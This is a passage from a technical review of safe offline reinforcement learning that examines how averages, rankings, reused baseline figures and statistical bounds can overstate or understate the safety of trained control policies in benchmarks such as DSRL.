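| FISOR-IL, guessed costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

BC-Safe imitated only the slow, safe runs, which made it slower without preventing violations. It took more than twice as long as DexDICE and still came too close to obstacles in nearly 4 per cent of steps. Guessed cost labels badly affected FISOR-IL in simulation, so its result here is little evidence of how FISOR would perform with true labels.

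The robot trial includes real sensor noise and friction, which the simulated comparisons lack. But the training data came from the same robot, so they already reflected its noise and way of moving. The trial doesn't test transfer from simulation to hardware or from one vehicle to another, and it included only ten runs in one small arena.

DexDICE also has a theorem that, with high probability, an ideal policy never enters the unsafe region, provided that the classifier's error is small everywhere and anything inside the demonstrated safe region is really safe. The second assumption could fail if the floor became slippery, because braking at a distance that was safe in the recordings might then be too late. The trained policy also differs from the ideal one, because it draws actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability, including actions outside the safe region. Seo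 and colleagues acknowledge this gap and offer a correction step that moves each proposed action back towards the safe region. The correction narrows the gap and lowers return modestly, but it can't close the gap completely, because some states may have no recorded safe action nearby.

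## When do averages and rankings mislead?

A single cost figure in the original DSRL results is an average over test episodes, training runs and cost limits, and the suite averages combine these figures across up to 21 tasks. Each of these steps can hide violations. Rankings can also mislead, because the order of the methods can depend on the cost limit, how returns are scaled and which paper the figures come from.

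### Averaging over cost limits

Liu and colleagues use three cost limits to see whether a method adapts to different safety requirements, but results averaged over the three limits can't show this. The table compares three invented policies at the Safety-Gymnasium limits.

| Mean cost at the three limits | Limit 20 | Limit 40 | Limit 80 | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.73 | safe |
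| 34, 34, 34 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.99 | safe |
| 19, 38, 76 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | safe |

The first policy exceeds the strictest limit by a quarter and still counts as safe. Its average is also lower than the third policy's, even though the third is the only one that adapts to the limit and never exceeds it.

A policy with the same cost at every limit passes if that cost is at most the harmonic mean of the limits, which is 34.3 here. It can therefore exceed the strictest limit by 71 per cent and still pass. The same is true in the other two suites, where the limits are 10, 20 and 40.

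This affects BC-All's entries in the table. BC-All ignores the cost limit, so its expected cost is the same at all three limits. Its normalised cost on PointGoal1 averaged 0.95, which implies a mean cost of about 33 and a normalised cost of 1.63 at the strictest limit. By the same calculation, BC-All exceeded the strictest limit on four of the seven tasks where its average counts as safe, though only narrowly on one of them.

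An average can also hide compliance. A method with mean costs of 60, 20 and 20 at limits of 20, 40 and 80 complies at two of the three limits, but its average normalized cost is 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1.

### Averaging over tasks

In the MoViL comparison by Wang and Zhang, LSPC has an average normalised cost of 0.88 on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, which is within the limit. But it exceeded the limit on four of them, with costs from 1.34 to 1.83. The average stayed within the limit because three of the other tasks had costs of 0.22 or less.

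LSPC stayed within the limit on five of the nine driving tasks, although its average of 1.09 across all nine makes it look unsafe. On those five tasks, its return averaged 0.77, compared with 0.66 for MoViL.

The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two methods. The main results table in Liu et al. (2023) shows three representative driving tasks, and the appendix shows all nine.

| Average normalised cost on MetaDrive | BC-Safe | BCQ-Lag |
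|---|---|---|
| Three representative tasks | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| All nine tasks | 0.58 | 2.05 |

On the three representative tasks, BC-Safe had normalised costs of 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, so the third task alone pushed its average over the limit. That task also accounts for 62 per cent of its total cost over all nine tasks. Normalised cost can't fall below 0 but has no upper bound, so one very bad task can outweigh many good ones in an average.

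Average return can also mislead, because it includes return that a method earned while exceeding the limit. Leaving out the tasks where a method exceeded the limit doesn't fully solve this, since each method's average would then cover a different set of tasks.

### Ranking safe methods by return

The usual rule for picking a winner on each task discards every method with a normalised cost above 1 and chooses the one with the highest return among the rest. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* follows DSRL in treating safety as the primary criterion, and reports that FISOR has the highest return on most tasks. FISOR wins on 20 of 26 tasks by this rule, but has the highest return on only one if cost is ignored.

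The rule is partly meant to produce that difference, since unsafe return shouldn't count. But in 15 of FISOR's 20 wins, no other method both stayed within the limit and had a return above zero. FISOR won on SwimmerVelocity with a return of −0.04, below the worst recorded run, because all six other methods exceeded the limit. A win on such a task shows that FISOR complied where the others didn't, but not that its policy was useful.

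The rule also means that a tiny change in cost can change the ranking if it moves a method across the normalised limit of 1. On CarRun, TREBI, which uses a diffusion model to generate safe trajectories, had a return of 0.97 at a normalised cost of 1.01, and COptiDICE won with a return of 0.92 at zero cost. The limit was 5 per episode, so over 60 test episodes TREBI was allowed a total cost of 300 and had about 303. It would have won with three fewer units of cost, and a repeat of the test could easily change the total by that much.

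Once a method's cost is below the limit, lowering it further does not improve its rank under the rule. A method with a return of 0.60 and a cost of 0.99 ranks above one with a return of 0.59 and zero cost. Ranking methods this way suits an energy budget better than a ban on collisions.

Results also depend on how strict the limit is. The FISOR experiments used limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, to imitate safety-critical applications. CDT stayed within these limits on eight of 26 tasks, compared with 16 of the same tasks under the looser limits in the DSRL results. The stricter limits are reasonable for their purpose, but they favour methods that aim for zero violations over methods that try to use the violations the limit allows.

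### What the return scale does

Rescaling returns by the lowest and highest values recorded for each task can change how methods rank on average return across tasks, though not how they rank on any single task.

Suppose method A earns 100 on each of two tasks, while method B earns 150 on the first and 60 on the second. If recorded returns run from 0 to 200 on both tasks, A's normalized returns average 0.50 and B's average 0.53, so B is ahead. Adding one reckless run with a return of 1,000 to the first task's record lowers A's average to 0.30 and B's to 0.23, which puts A ahead. Neither policy has changed, but a difference in return on the first task now counts one-fifth as much in the average.

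The lower end of the scale can also distort an average. In the FISOR comparison, CPQ's return averaged 0.02 across the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but 0.15 across the eight other than AntVelocity, where it scored −1.01. One could instead set the top of the scale to a high return among the safe trajectories. That would keep unsafe trajectories from raising the top of the scale, though safe ones that got high returns by luck still could.

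### The same method in different papers

FISOR and LSPC appear in both the FOCAL and MoViL comparisons. The limits on the shared tasks were 5 and 10, so the table converts normalised costs to mean episodic cost. Entries are normalised return/mean cost.

| Method and task | FOCAL comparison | MoViL comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR, EasyDense | 0.36 / 1.25 | 0.52 / 12.6 |
| FISOR, AntRun | 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 7.6 |
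| LSPC, AntRun | 0.15 / 0.0 | 0.94 / 14.6 |
| LSPC, BallCircle | 0.41 / 0.0 | 0.29 / 18.3 |
| LSPC, CarRun | 0.97 / 10.3 | 0.75 / 2.2 |

FISOR trains without a cost limit, so the different limits can't explain why its results differ between the two comparisons. On AntRun, its return was the same in both, but its cost was about 50 times as high in the second. Wang and Zhang's FISOR policies would have exceeded a limit of 5 on four of the 17 tasks, while FISOR met that limit on all 17 in the FOCAL comparison.

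LSPC's results vary even more between the two comparisons. On AntRun, the difference could be a trade-off, with one policy cautious and the other fast. A trade-off can't explain the difference on BallCircle, because the second policy had both a lower return and a higher cost. LSPC's safety verdict differs between the comparisons on five of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and on four of those it changed from safe to unsafe even though the second comparison had a looser limit.

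Several things could cause such differences, including random variation between training runs and changes in code version, settings or training length. Both tables also label the method only as LSPC, which could mean LSPC-S or LSPC-O.

Results for the same method can also differ when experiments use the same limit. The O3SRL and FISOR experiments both tested CPQ and COptiDICE on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with the same limit and the same numbers of training runs and test episodes. CPQ stayed within the limit on five tasks in the O3SRL experiments and on two in the FISOR experiments. On BallRun, its normalised cost was 2.20 in one set of experiments and 13.67 in the other.

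COptiDICE was much more consistent than CPQ. Its returns in the two sets of experiments differed by at most 0.05 on any task, and in both sets it met the limit only on CarRun. This suggests that CPQ itself is unstable, as expected of a method that depends heavily on an inflated cost critic. Another possible explanation is that the settings differed more for CPQ than for COptiDICE.

### Reused baseline figures

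Agreement between papers can also mislead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* and the original FISOR paper share 24 tasks and six baseline methods. All 288 mean returns and costs for these are identical to two decimal places.

According to its appendix, the FOCAL paper used the implementations in OSRL, the benchmark's code library, for five of the six methods and the official code for FISOR. The two tables almost certainly share a source, because small differences in hardware and software usually change the outcome of training a neural network, even when the code and random seeds are the same. The match doesn't show how the figures passed from one table to the other.

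Reusing published figures is often sensible because it saves computing time and avoids the risk of running someone else's method badly. But the two tables then count as one piece of evidence, so the second does not replicate FISOR's results on those 24 tasks. The MoViL comparison and the 38-task comparison by Seo and colleagues give different figures, so they do add some evidence.

Some of CPQ's figures in the MoViL comparison raise another question.

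| Task | CPQ in the FISOR comparison (limit 5) | CPQ in the MoViL comparison (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.85 / 13.67 | 0.85 / 13.67 |
| BallCircle | 0.40 / 4.37 | 0.40 / 4.37 |
| CarCircle | 0.49 / 4.48 | 0.49 / 4.48 |
| DroneCircle | −0.27 / 1.29 | −0.27 / 1.29 |

If both sets of figures are correct, CPQ's mean cost doubled on all four tasks while its return stayed the same, because the normalised costs are equal but the limits differ. On BallRun, it would have risen from 68 to 137. This is very unlikely to happen by chance on four tasks, so the figures were probably copied from an earlier table without adjusting for the new limit. The match doesn't prove this or show which table was used. CPQ's results on three other tasks (AntRun, CarRun and DroneRun) differ between the two comparisons, so at least those must come from elsewhere. BCQ-Lag's cost on CarRun is also the same in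 both (2.51), but its returns differ, and a single match could be chance.

If the four costs belong to a limit of 5, they should be halved for a limit of 10. CPQ's normalised cost on DroneCircle would then be about 0.65, which counts as safe, and its average over the suite would be 1.61 instead of 3.10. MoViL would still be far ahead, because CPQ's return on DroneCircle was negative and its costs on the other three tasks would remain more than twice the limit.

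### Settings chosen in the simulator

Later researchers have chosen settings by running trained policies in the simulator, as was done for the original DSRL results. An offline user can't safely do this.

The FOCAL experiments, for example, compared 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate actions on five tasks from the main results before settling on 16. Cost stayed within the limit for every choice. Average return over the five tasks was 0.44 with one candidate, 0.54 with 16 and 0.51 with 64. The test may have had little influence on the choice, though, because FISOR already used 16 candidates. FISOR's number came partly from a test on CarPush1, which is also in the main results.

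Wang and Zhang chose MoViL's threshold $p_{\min}$ based on its return and cost on three benchmark tasks. However, MoViL, FISOR and FOCAL each use one group of settings for a whole comparison, which allows much less tuning than choosing separate settings for every task.

Choosing the best result also makes a method look safer than it is. Suppose five settings all have a true normalised cost of 1.1, just above the limit of 1, and random variation gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.3. A setting chosen in advance would appear safe 37 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five would appear safe 90 per cent of the time. Scoring the chosen setting on new test episodes, rather than the ones used to choose it, would correct the score.

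The same applies to checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. If a policy's cost keeps crossing the limit during training, as it did when FOCAL used weighted imitation, whether the policy is judged safe depends on when training stops. Someone with a simulator could save 20 copies and keep the one with the highest return at an acceptable cost. An offline user would have to fix the stopping point in advance or choose it from the recorded data.

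MoViL's stopping rule shows how the second option can work. The method sets aside some recorded states and, after each round of shrinking the safe set, measures the share of them still in it. The rounds end when that share nearly stops changing, which took 20 to 23 rounds in the Dubins car test. The rule needs no new episodes, but it only checks that the set is stable, and a stable set could still be wrong.

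### Other ways to summarise results

The simplest improvement is to publish the result for every task at every limit. The FOCAL and MoViL papers do this for the single limit they use on each task, which is why the problems above are visible. The full results are long (seven methods on 38 tasks at three limits give 798 pairs of return and cost), and readers will still want a summary.

An average over several cost limits can hide how a method responds as the limit changes, which a return-cost curve would show. The FISOR experiments tested several methods at three limits in three environments. Most methods that use a cost limit were very sensitive to its value, and in some cases a stricter limit led to a higher final cost.

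Drawing the curve is harder for methods that train without a limit, because the researcher has to vary some other setting, and changing it may not trade return against cost. In the FOCAL experiments, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 64 on Walker2dVelocity lowered cost from 0.50 to 0.31 and return from 0.75 to 0.69. But on HopperVelocity, increasing it from 1 to 16 raised return and lowered cost.

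Another option is to compare costs at equal return. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested SafeQIL, a method that learns by trial and error with the help of 40 human demonstrations per task and never observes the cost. On PointCircle2, SafeQIL and a competing method, VICRL, earned almost the same return (27.06 and 26.29), but VICRL was clearly safer, with a cost of 5.49 compared with 29.28 for SafeQIL.

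Methods rarely earn such similar returns, but a mixture of two policies can match any return between theirs. On DroneCircle in the FOCAL comparison, CDT had a return of 0.55 at a cost of 1.29, FOCAL had 0.54 at zero cost, and BCQ-Lag had 0.95 at 18.56. Using BCQ-Lag's policy for one flight in 41 and FOCAL's for the rest would match CDT's return at an expected cost of 0.45. CDT was therefore a poor choice on this task if only the mean matters. But each BCQ-Lag flight would have an expected cost of 93 before normalization, against a limit of 5, so this comparison has the same weakness as mean cost as a measure of safety.

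Papadopoulos and Vouros rank methods by a trade-off ratio, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method that ignores safety, as the reference. If every method has a higher cost than SAC, they choose the one with the lowest cost. Otherwise, they choose the one with the best trade-off between the reduction in cost and the return kept. They also tuned SafeQIL and its competitors to improve this trade-off.

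On PointGoal1, SafeQIL ranked first with a cost of 34.22 and a return of 5.27, while SAC had a cost of 49.15 and a return of 27.47. SafeQIL's cost was therefore 30 per cent lower than SAC's, but its return was 81 per cent lower. The human demonstrators had a return of 11.39 at zero cost, so a policy with twice SafeQIL's return and no violations was possible. A comparison with an unsafe reference such as SAC doesn't show how far the top-ranked method falls short of such a policy.

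A ratio also doesn't show whether a policy is safe enough. Removing 10 per cent of the cost for 5 per cent of the return can score the same as removing 80 per cent for 40 per cent, even if only the second policy meets the limit. The score also depends on which method the policy is compared with. On CarButton1, SafeQIL's cost was 77 per cent lower than SAC's, but 85 per cent lower than that of one version of PPO, another method that ignores safety. A cost limit is more useful than a ratio for choosing a policy to deploy.

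Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean for reinforcement learning results in general. It averages the middle half of the scores, so one extreme result has little effect. This works well for return. For example, CPQ's score of −1.01 on AntVelocity would no longer dominate its average.

An interquartile mean of costs leaves out the highest costs, which matter most. FISOR exceeded the limit on four of 38 tasks in the comparison by Seo and colleagues, but an interquartile mean would drop the nine highest costs, including all four failures. LSPC would still appear safe on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks in the MoViL comparison, where its interquartile mean cost is 0.93.

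Performance profiles, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommended, keep the whole distribution by showing the share of results that reach each threshold. The table applies this to the 17 tasks in the MoViL comparison, using the published figures. The last two columns count only tasks where the method also stayed within the limit.

| Method | Cost ≤ 0.1 | Cost ≤ 0.5 | Cost ≤ 1 | Cost ≤ 1.5 | Within the limit, return ≥ 0.3 | Within the limit, return ≥ 0.5 |
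|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GSCO | 12 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| FISOR | 9 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| CPQ | 5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| LSPC | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| CDT | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 |

The cost columns show that the number of tasks a method passes can depend heavily on the cost limit. LSPC passes only nine tasks at the usual limit, but the same results would pass 14 if the limit were 1.5 times as high.

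The order changes when return is considered as well as compliance. CPQ complied on more tasks than LSPC, but its return was at least 0.3 on only one of the tasks where it complied. LSPC both complied and had a return of at least 0.5 on five tasks. FISOR did so on fewer, although it complied on almost twice as many tasks overall as LSPC. On these figures, someone who can test each policy before using it might reasonably prefer LSPC to FISOR, while someone who can't would have more reason to choose FISOR.

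## What does a low measured violation rate say about future episodes?

If a policy exceeds the cost limit in a share $p$ of its episodes, the chance that 20 independent test episodes all stay within the limit is $(1-p)^{20}$. This chance is 5 per cent when $p$ is 13.9 per cent. So after 20 episodes without a violation, a researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the policy violates the limit in at most about one episode in seven.

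| Clean episodes of one policy | 95% upper bound on its violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one of the 20 episodes had a violation, the bound would rise to 21.6 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a car that makes two trips a day would have about seven violations a year.

Most comparisons in earlier sections use 60 episodes per task, 20 for each of three policies from separate training runs. If all 60 are clean, the 4.9 per cent bound applies to the average violation rate of the three policies. One policy could violate the limit in 13.8 per cent of its episodes and the other two never, and the average would be 4.6 per cent, which is within the bound. Anyone who deploys a single policy has only that policy's 20 episodes as direct evidence about it.

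### What a printed figure can hide

Benchmark tables usually give mean cost, rounded to two decimal places. With a cost limit of 5, a single violating step in 60 episodes gives a mean cost of 0.017 and a normalised cost of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00.

The standard deviation beside the mean may reveal such a step. The run that contains it has a normalised cost of 0.01 and the other two runs have zero, so the sample standard deviation is 0.006, which rounds to 0.01. FOCAL's zeros at a limit of 5 come with a standard deviation of 0.00, so those runs probably had no violating steps. On the running tasks, where the limit is 10, the mean and standard deviation would both still round to 0.00 with one violating step.

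A large standard deviation can show that at least one trained policy exceeded the cost limit even though the average did not. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that FOCAL has a normalised cost of 0.65 on CarGoal2, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs, and counts it as safe. If all three policies had stayed within the limit, their costs would lie between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation could be at most 0.58, which occurs when two costs are at one end of the range and one is at the other. At least one of the policies must therefore have exceeded the limit.

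As with O3SRL on DroneRun, the figures imply that one run had nearly all the cost. In this case, that run's normalised cost was about 1.9, or a mean cost of about 19 against a limit of 10.

Over 20 episodes, that is a total cost of about 380. The car may have exceeded the limit in most episodes, or it may have got stuck in a hazard once for several hundred steps and driven safely the rest of the time. The published figures fit both possibilities, but the car would be much more likely to exceed the limit in the next episode if it had done so in most of the earlier ones.

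### The policy, the training procedure and the environment

More test episodes give a better estimate of one policy's violation rate, but they give little information about the policy the next training run will produce. Suppose a researcher trains three policies and knows for certain that all three are safe. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy could still be as high as 63 per cent. After five safe runs the upper bound is 45 per cent, and it takes 29 safe runs to bring it below 10 per cent. If one of three policies is unsafe, as on CarGoal2, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of runs that produce an unsafe policy is about 1 to 91 per cent.

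This matters less to a team that deploys a policy it has already tested than to one that retrains the method on its own data. The second team depends on the training procedure, and three runs are very weak evidence about how that procedure performs.

Haroon and Fleming's experiments in *Certified Safety Curation* show the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. They trained five policies on each of 15 tasks with their filter-and-clone method and tested each policy in 100 episodes, then again in 2,000 fresh ones. The larger test did not change which tasks counted as safe on mean cost, but it showed large differences between training runs. On PointCircle1, where the budget is 25, two of the five policies had mean costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three were between 4.7 and 7.3. The average across all five was 21.0, so the task still counted as safe.

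Haroon and Fleming then looked for a way to spot such policies before running them. The size of the training selection and its share of unsafe trajectories both correlated with the policy's cost, but each explained only about a tenth of the variation. Of the 15 policies that failed the larger test, eight exceeded the budget even in their median episode, so they violated it routinely.

All the bounds above assume that future episodes resemble the test episodes. Suppose a tenth of real trips take place in rain, but the simulator has no rain. A policy that violates the limit on a fifth of wet trips will then do so on 2 per cent of all trips, and no number of dry test episodes would reveal these violations. Researchers have tested these methods very little under changed dynamics.

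### Rare and severe episodes

A policy might have zero cost in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Its mean cost would be 1, well within a limit of 10. A test of 60 episodes would miss the costly one 94 per cent of the time, and the measured cost would then be zero.

The possibility of such episodes also makes it hard to prove that mean cost is within the limit. After 20 clean episodes, the policy might still violate in up to 13.9 per cent of episodes. If an episode's cost can reach 1,000, the policy's mean cost might be as high as 139. Ruling out a mean above 10 by the same calculation takes 299 clean episodes.

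Haroon and Fleming use an empirical Bernstein bound, which also works when some test episodes have a cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean is at most

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat v$ are the mean and variance of the measured costs, $n$ is the number of episodes and $B$ is the highest possible cost of an episode. The last term allows for expensive episodes that the test may have missed. With $B = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is 71 for 100 episodes, so even a policy with no measured cost could not be shown to meet a budget of 20 or 25. For 2,000 episodes it is 3.5, which is why they ran the larger test.

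On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound was within the budget for all five policies. Each bound holds separately with 90 per cent confidence, so some of the 75 bounds may be wrong.

A policy whose mean cost is proven to be within budget can still go over budget in many episodes. On PointGoal2, the bound on mean cost was 24.0, just under the budget of 25. But in the earlier 100-episode tests on the same task, the 90 per cent upper bound on the share of episodes over budget was 31.8 per cent. That figure pools 500 episodes from five policies, so the observed share can't have been much lower. Over all 15 tasks, the same bound was 22.4 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for policies that cloned the whole dataset.

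Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level of 5 per cent is the mean cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. The four sets in the first section have 20 drives each, so their CVaR at this level is the cost of the worst drive, which is 100, 5, 11 and 11 respectively. Three of the four sets meet a limit of 10 on mean cost, but only the set with a cost of 5 on every drive meets the same limit on CVaR.

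If CVaR at 5 per cent is within the limit, at most 5 per cent of episodes can exceed the limit. This also restricts their average severity. Applying the same limit to the mean is much weaker, because it allows CVaR at this level to reach 20 times the limit.

The stricter measure can lower return considerably. In the earlier two-action task, the fast action has a cost of 2 and the limit is 1. If the limit applies to average cost, a policy can choose the fast action half the time and get a return of 8. If it applies to CVaR at 5 per cent, the policy can choose the fast action in only 2.5 per cent of episodes, and its return falls to 6.1, close to the 6 it would get by always choosing the careful action.

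CVaR is also hard to estimate. The worst 5 per cent of 20 episodes is one episode, and a rare disaster that did not occur in the test has no effect on the estimate. Tail measures therefore need more test episodes than the mean, or a justified assumption about the worst possible cost.

### Estimating cost before the policy runs

Thousands of test episodes are cheap in a simulator but may be too dangerous in reality. High-confidence off-policy evaluation tries to bound a new policy's cost using only recorded episodes. The usual tool is importance sampling, which gives each recorded trajectory $\tau_i$ the weight

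$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy. A drive counts for more if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it. The average of $w_i\,C(\tau_i)$ then estimates the new policy's expected cost, and statistical inequalities put a margin around the estimate.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses bounds of this kind to decide whether a new policy is good enough to replace an existing one. Thomas and colleagues later developed the idea into Seldonian algorithms. The user states a constraint and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of breaking it. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost is within the limit, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it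 reports that it found no solution.

The separate test data matter because a policy chosen for its low estimated cost on one dataset will tend to look safer on that dataset than it is. The method can also bound the episode violation rate, by replacing each episode's cost with 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise.

The weights are a serious problem in long episodes. Suppose a drive consists of 100 decisions, and at each one the recorded driver has a 90 per cent chance of doing what the new policy would do. Only about one recorded drive in 38,000 would match the new policy from start to finish, so a dataset of 1,000 drives has a 97 per cent chance of containing no match. If there is no match, every weight is zero and so is the estimated cost, even though no complete drive in the data shows what the new policy would do.

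A careful bound avoids this false reassurance by estimating the unused cost, which is the highest possible cost minus the actual cost. With no matching drives, the estimated unused cost is zero, so the bound on the policy's cost is the maximum possible and the test rejects the policy. On long tasks, however, the test may reject nearly every policy that differs much from the recorded behaviour.

The guarantee also requires independent episodes, an unchanged environment, and known behaviour probabilities that are positive for every action the new policy might take. DSRL doesn't meet these conditions, because merging and density filtering left data that are not a random sample from any known policy. A neural network could estimate the behaviour probabilities, but the result would then depend on the network's accuracy.

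### Shields built from a dataset

A shield forbids actions that carry too much risk, whatever return they promise. Computing one normally requires a model of the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a shield from recorded data for tasks with a finite number of states:

1. They count how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, and put an interval around every estimated probability. With 90 per cent confidence, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals.
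2. For every action, they compute the chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The calculation assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, but the safest possible actions from then on.
3. The shield permits the action if this chance is above $1-\theta$. The threshold $\theta$ is 0.2 in three of their four test problems and 0.01 in the other.

The margin on each side of an estimated probability is

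$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the data contain that action in that state and $\delta_T$ is the chance of error allotted to one transition. In a task with 768 possible transitions and an overall error chance of 10 per cent, 100 recorded attempts at an action leave a margin of 22 percentage points. Reducing it to about 2 points takes 10,000 attempts. With thin data, the shield will therefore forbid many actions that are actually safe.

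The main theorem shows that, with at least 90 per cent probability, the permitted actions meet the threshold. This doesn't limit a policy's total risk to $\theta$, because the threshold applies afresh at every step. Suppose a road has ten bends, and a car can take each one slowly without risk or fast with a 15 per cent chance of a crash. Taking the next bend fast leaves an 85 per cent chance of arriving safely if the car is careful afterwards, so a shield with $\theta = 0.2$ permits it. The same reasoning applies at every bend, so the shield also permits a car to drive fast throughout, which leaves only about a 20 per cent chance of completing the road. Galesloot and colleagues say that they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable.

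They also assume that someone has listed the unsafe and target states and knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Every state must have at least one action that meets the threshold. When a state has none, their implementation permits the actions that come closest to meeting it, and the theorem no longer applies. Their largest test problem, a version of Pacman, has about 118,000 states. MetaDrive states are continuous, so the exact same state may never occur twice, and counting outcomes would require grouping similar states first.

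Galesloot and colleagues added shields to two existing methods for improving on a recorded policy, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new data. On Pacman, the average performance of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs, at every dataset size. They call this worst-run average "1%-CVaR". Each run's performance is an expected return, so the figure shows how well the policies from the worst training runs perform on average, but not how bad a policy's worst episodes are.

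Shielding didn't lower return on the frozen-lake task. With small datasets, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but the shielded policies avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions and so had lower return. With more data, the shielded policies did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The experiments measure return, so their evidence on safety is indirect. In all four problems, unsafe states have negative rewards and safe states never do. A negative return therefore shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a positive return doesn't rule this out, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the losses.

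### A certificate for the training data

Haroon and Fleming certify the set of trajectories that their scoring network ranks as safest, which is easier to check than the policy that the method then clones from it. The share of these trajectories that exceed the cost budget should be at most $\alpha = 0.25$, and the chance of certifying a set that breaks this rule should be at most $\delta = 0.1$.

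To test this, they draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset and obtain one label for each, stating whether it exceeded the budget. The first candidate selection is the top 15 per cent of the ranking. If it contains $N$ trajectories, of which $m$ are among the 200 labelled ones and $k$ of those are unsafe, the test computes

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{U}{i}\binom{N-U}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}, \qquad U = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1 .$$

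Here $U$ is the smallest number of unsafe trajectories that would break the rule, and $p$ is the probability of drawing $k$ or fewer unsafe trajectories if the selection contained exactly $U$. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives $p$. If $p$ is at most 0.1, the selection passes, and the procedure tries the next larger one. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.

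In a dataset of 2,000 trajectories, the top 15 per cent is 300, and about 30 of these will have labels. The selection passes if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. Because the sample is small, an observed unsafe share of 13 per cent is about the highest that can support a claim that at most 25 per cent of the selection is unsafe. If the first selection fails, the procedure returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

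The method certified its selection on four of 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The cloned policies had a mean cost within the budget on 12 tasks, including those four. Certification is stricter than the benchmark in one respect, because it counts a trajectory with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. So a policy that fails certification won't necessarily violate the constraint.

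The 10 per cent error limit applies to the share of all random draws of the 200 labels in which the procedure issues a wrong certificate, so more than 10 per cent of the certificates it issues can be wrong. Haroon and Fleming simulated thousands of draws for each task. On PointGoal1, 65 per cent of the draws produced a certificate, and 7 per cent of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, only about 5 per cent of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. On both tasks, about 5 per cent of all draws produced a wrong certificate, which is within the limit. A certificate is therefore more trustworthy on a task where most draws would produce one, and the 200 labels also allow a rough estimate of that rate.

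The certificate covers the training set, not the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the trajectories in the selection returned after a refusal were unsafe, well within the 25 per cent rule, but the cloned policies had a mean cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. BC-Safe trains only on safe trajectories and still violates the constraint on some tasks. Across 235 selections, the share of unsafe trajectories explained 41 per cent of the within-task variation in the clones' costs. Cleaner data usually lower the cost, but much of it depends on other factors.

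Other learners can also train on the certified data. CDT exceeded the budget on both navigation tasks when trained on all the data. The table compares CDT trained on all the data with CDT trained on the certified selections. Entries are raw return/raw cost, and the budget is 20 for the first two tasks and 25 for the others.

| Task | CDT, all data | CDT, certified selection |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2756 / 5 | 2048 / 1 |
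| Walker2d | 2712 / 1 | 2686 / 3 |
| CarGoal1 | 26.06 / 36.9 | 7.46 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.17 / 36.8 | 5.22 / 5.4 |

All 36 CDT policies (three selections per task, with three training runs on each) stayed within the budget. CDT normally adds artificial examples during training, but the certified runs had to leave them out. Leaving them out when training on the full dataset raised cost on both navigation tasks, so the improvement there came from the selected data.

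The return on those two tasks fell by more than 70 per cent. Safety alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because COptiDICE on CarGoal1 and CPQ on PointGoal1 stayed within the same budget with more than twice the return. CDT's return was also slightly below that of plain cloning on certified selections.

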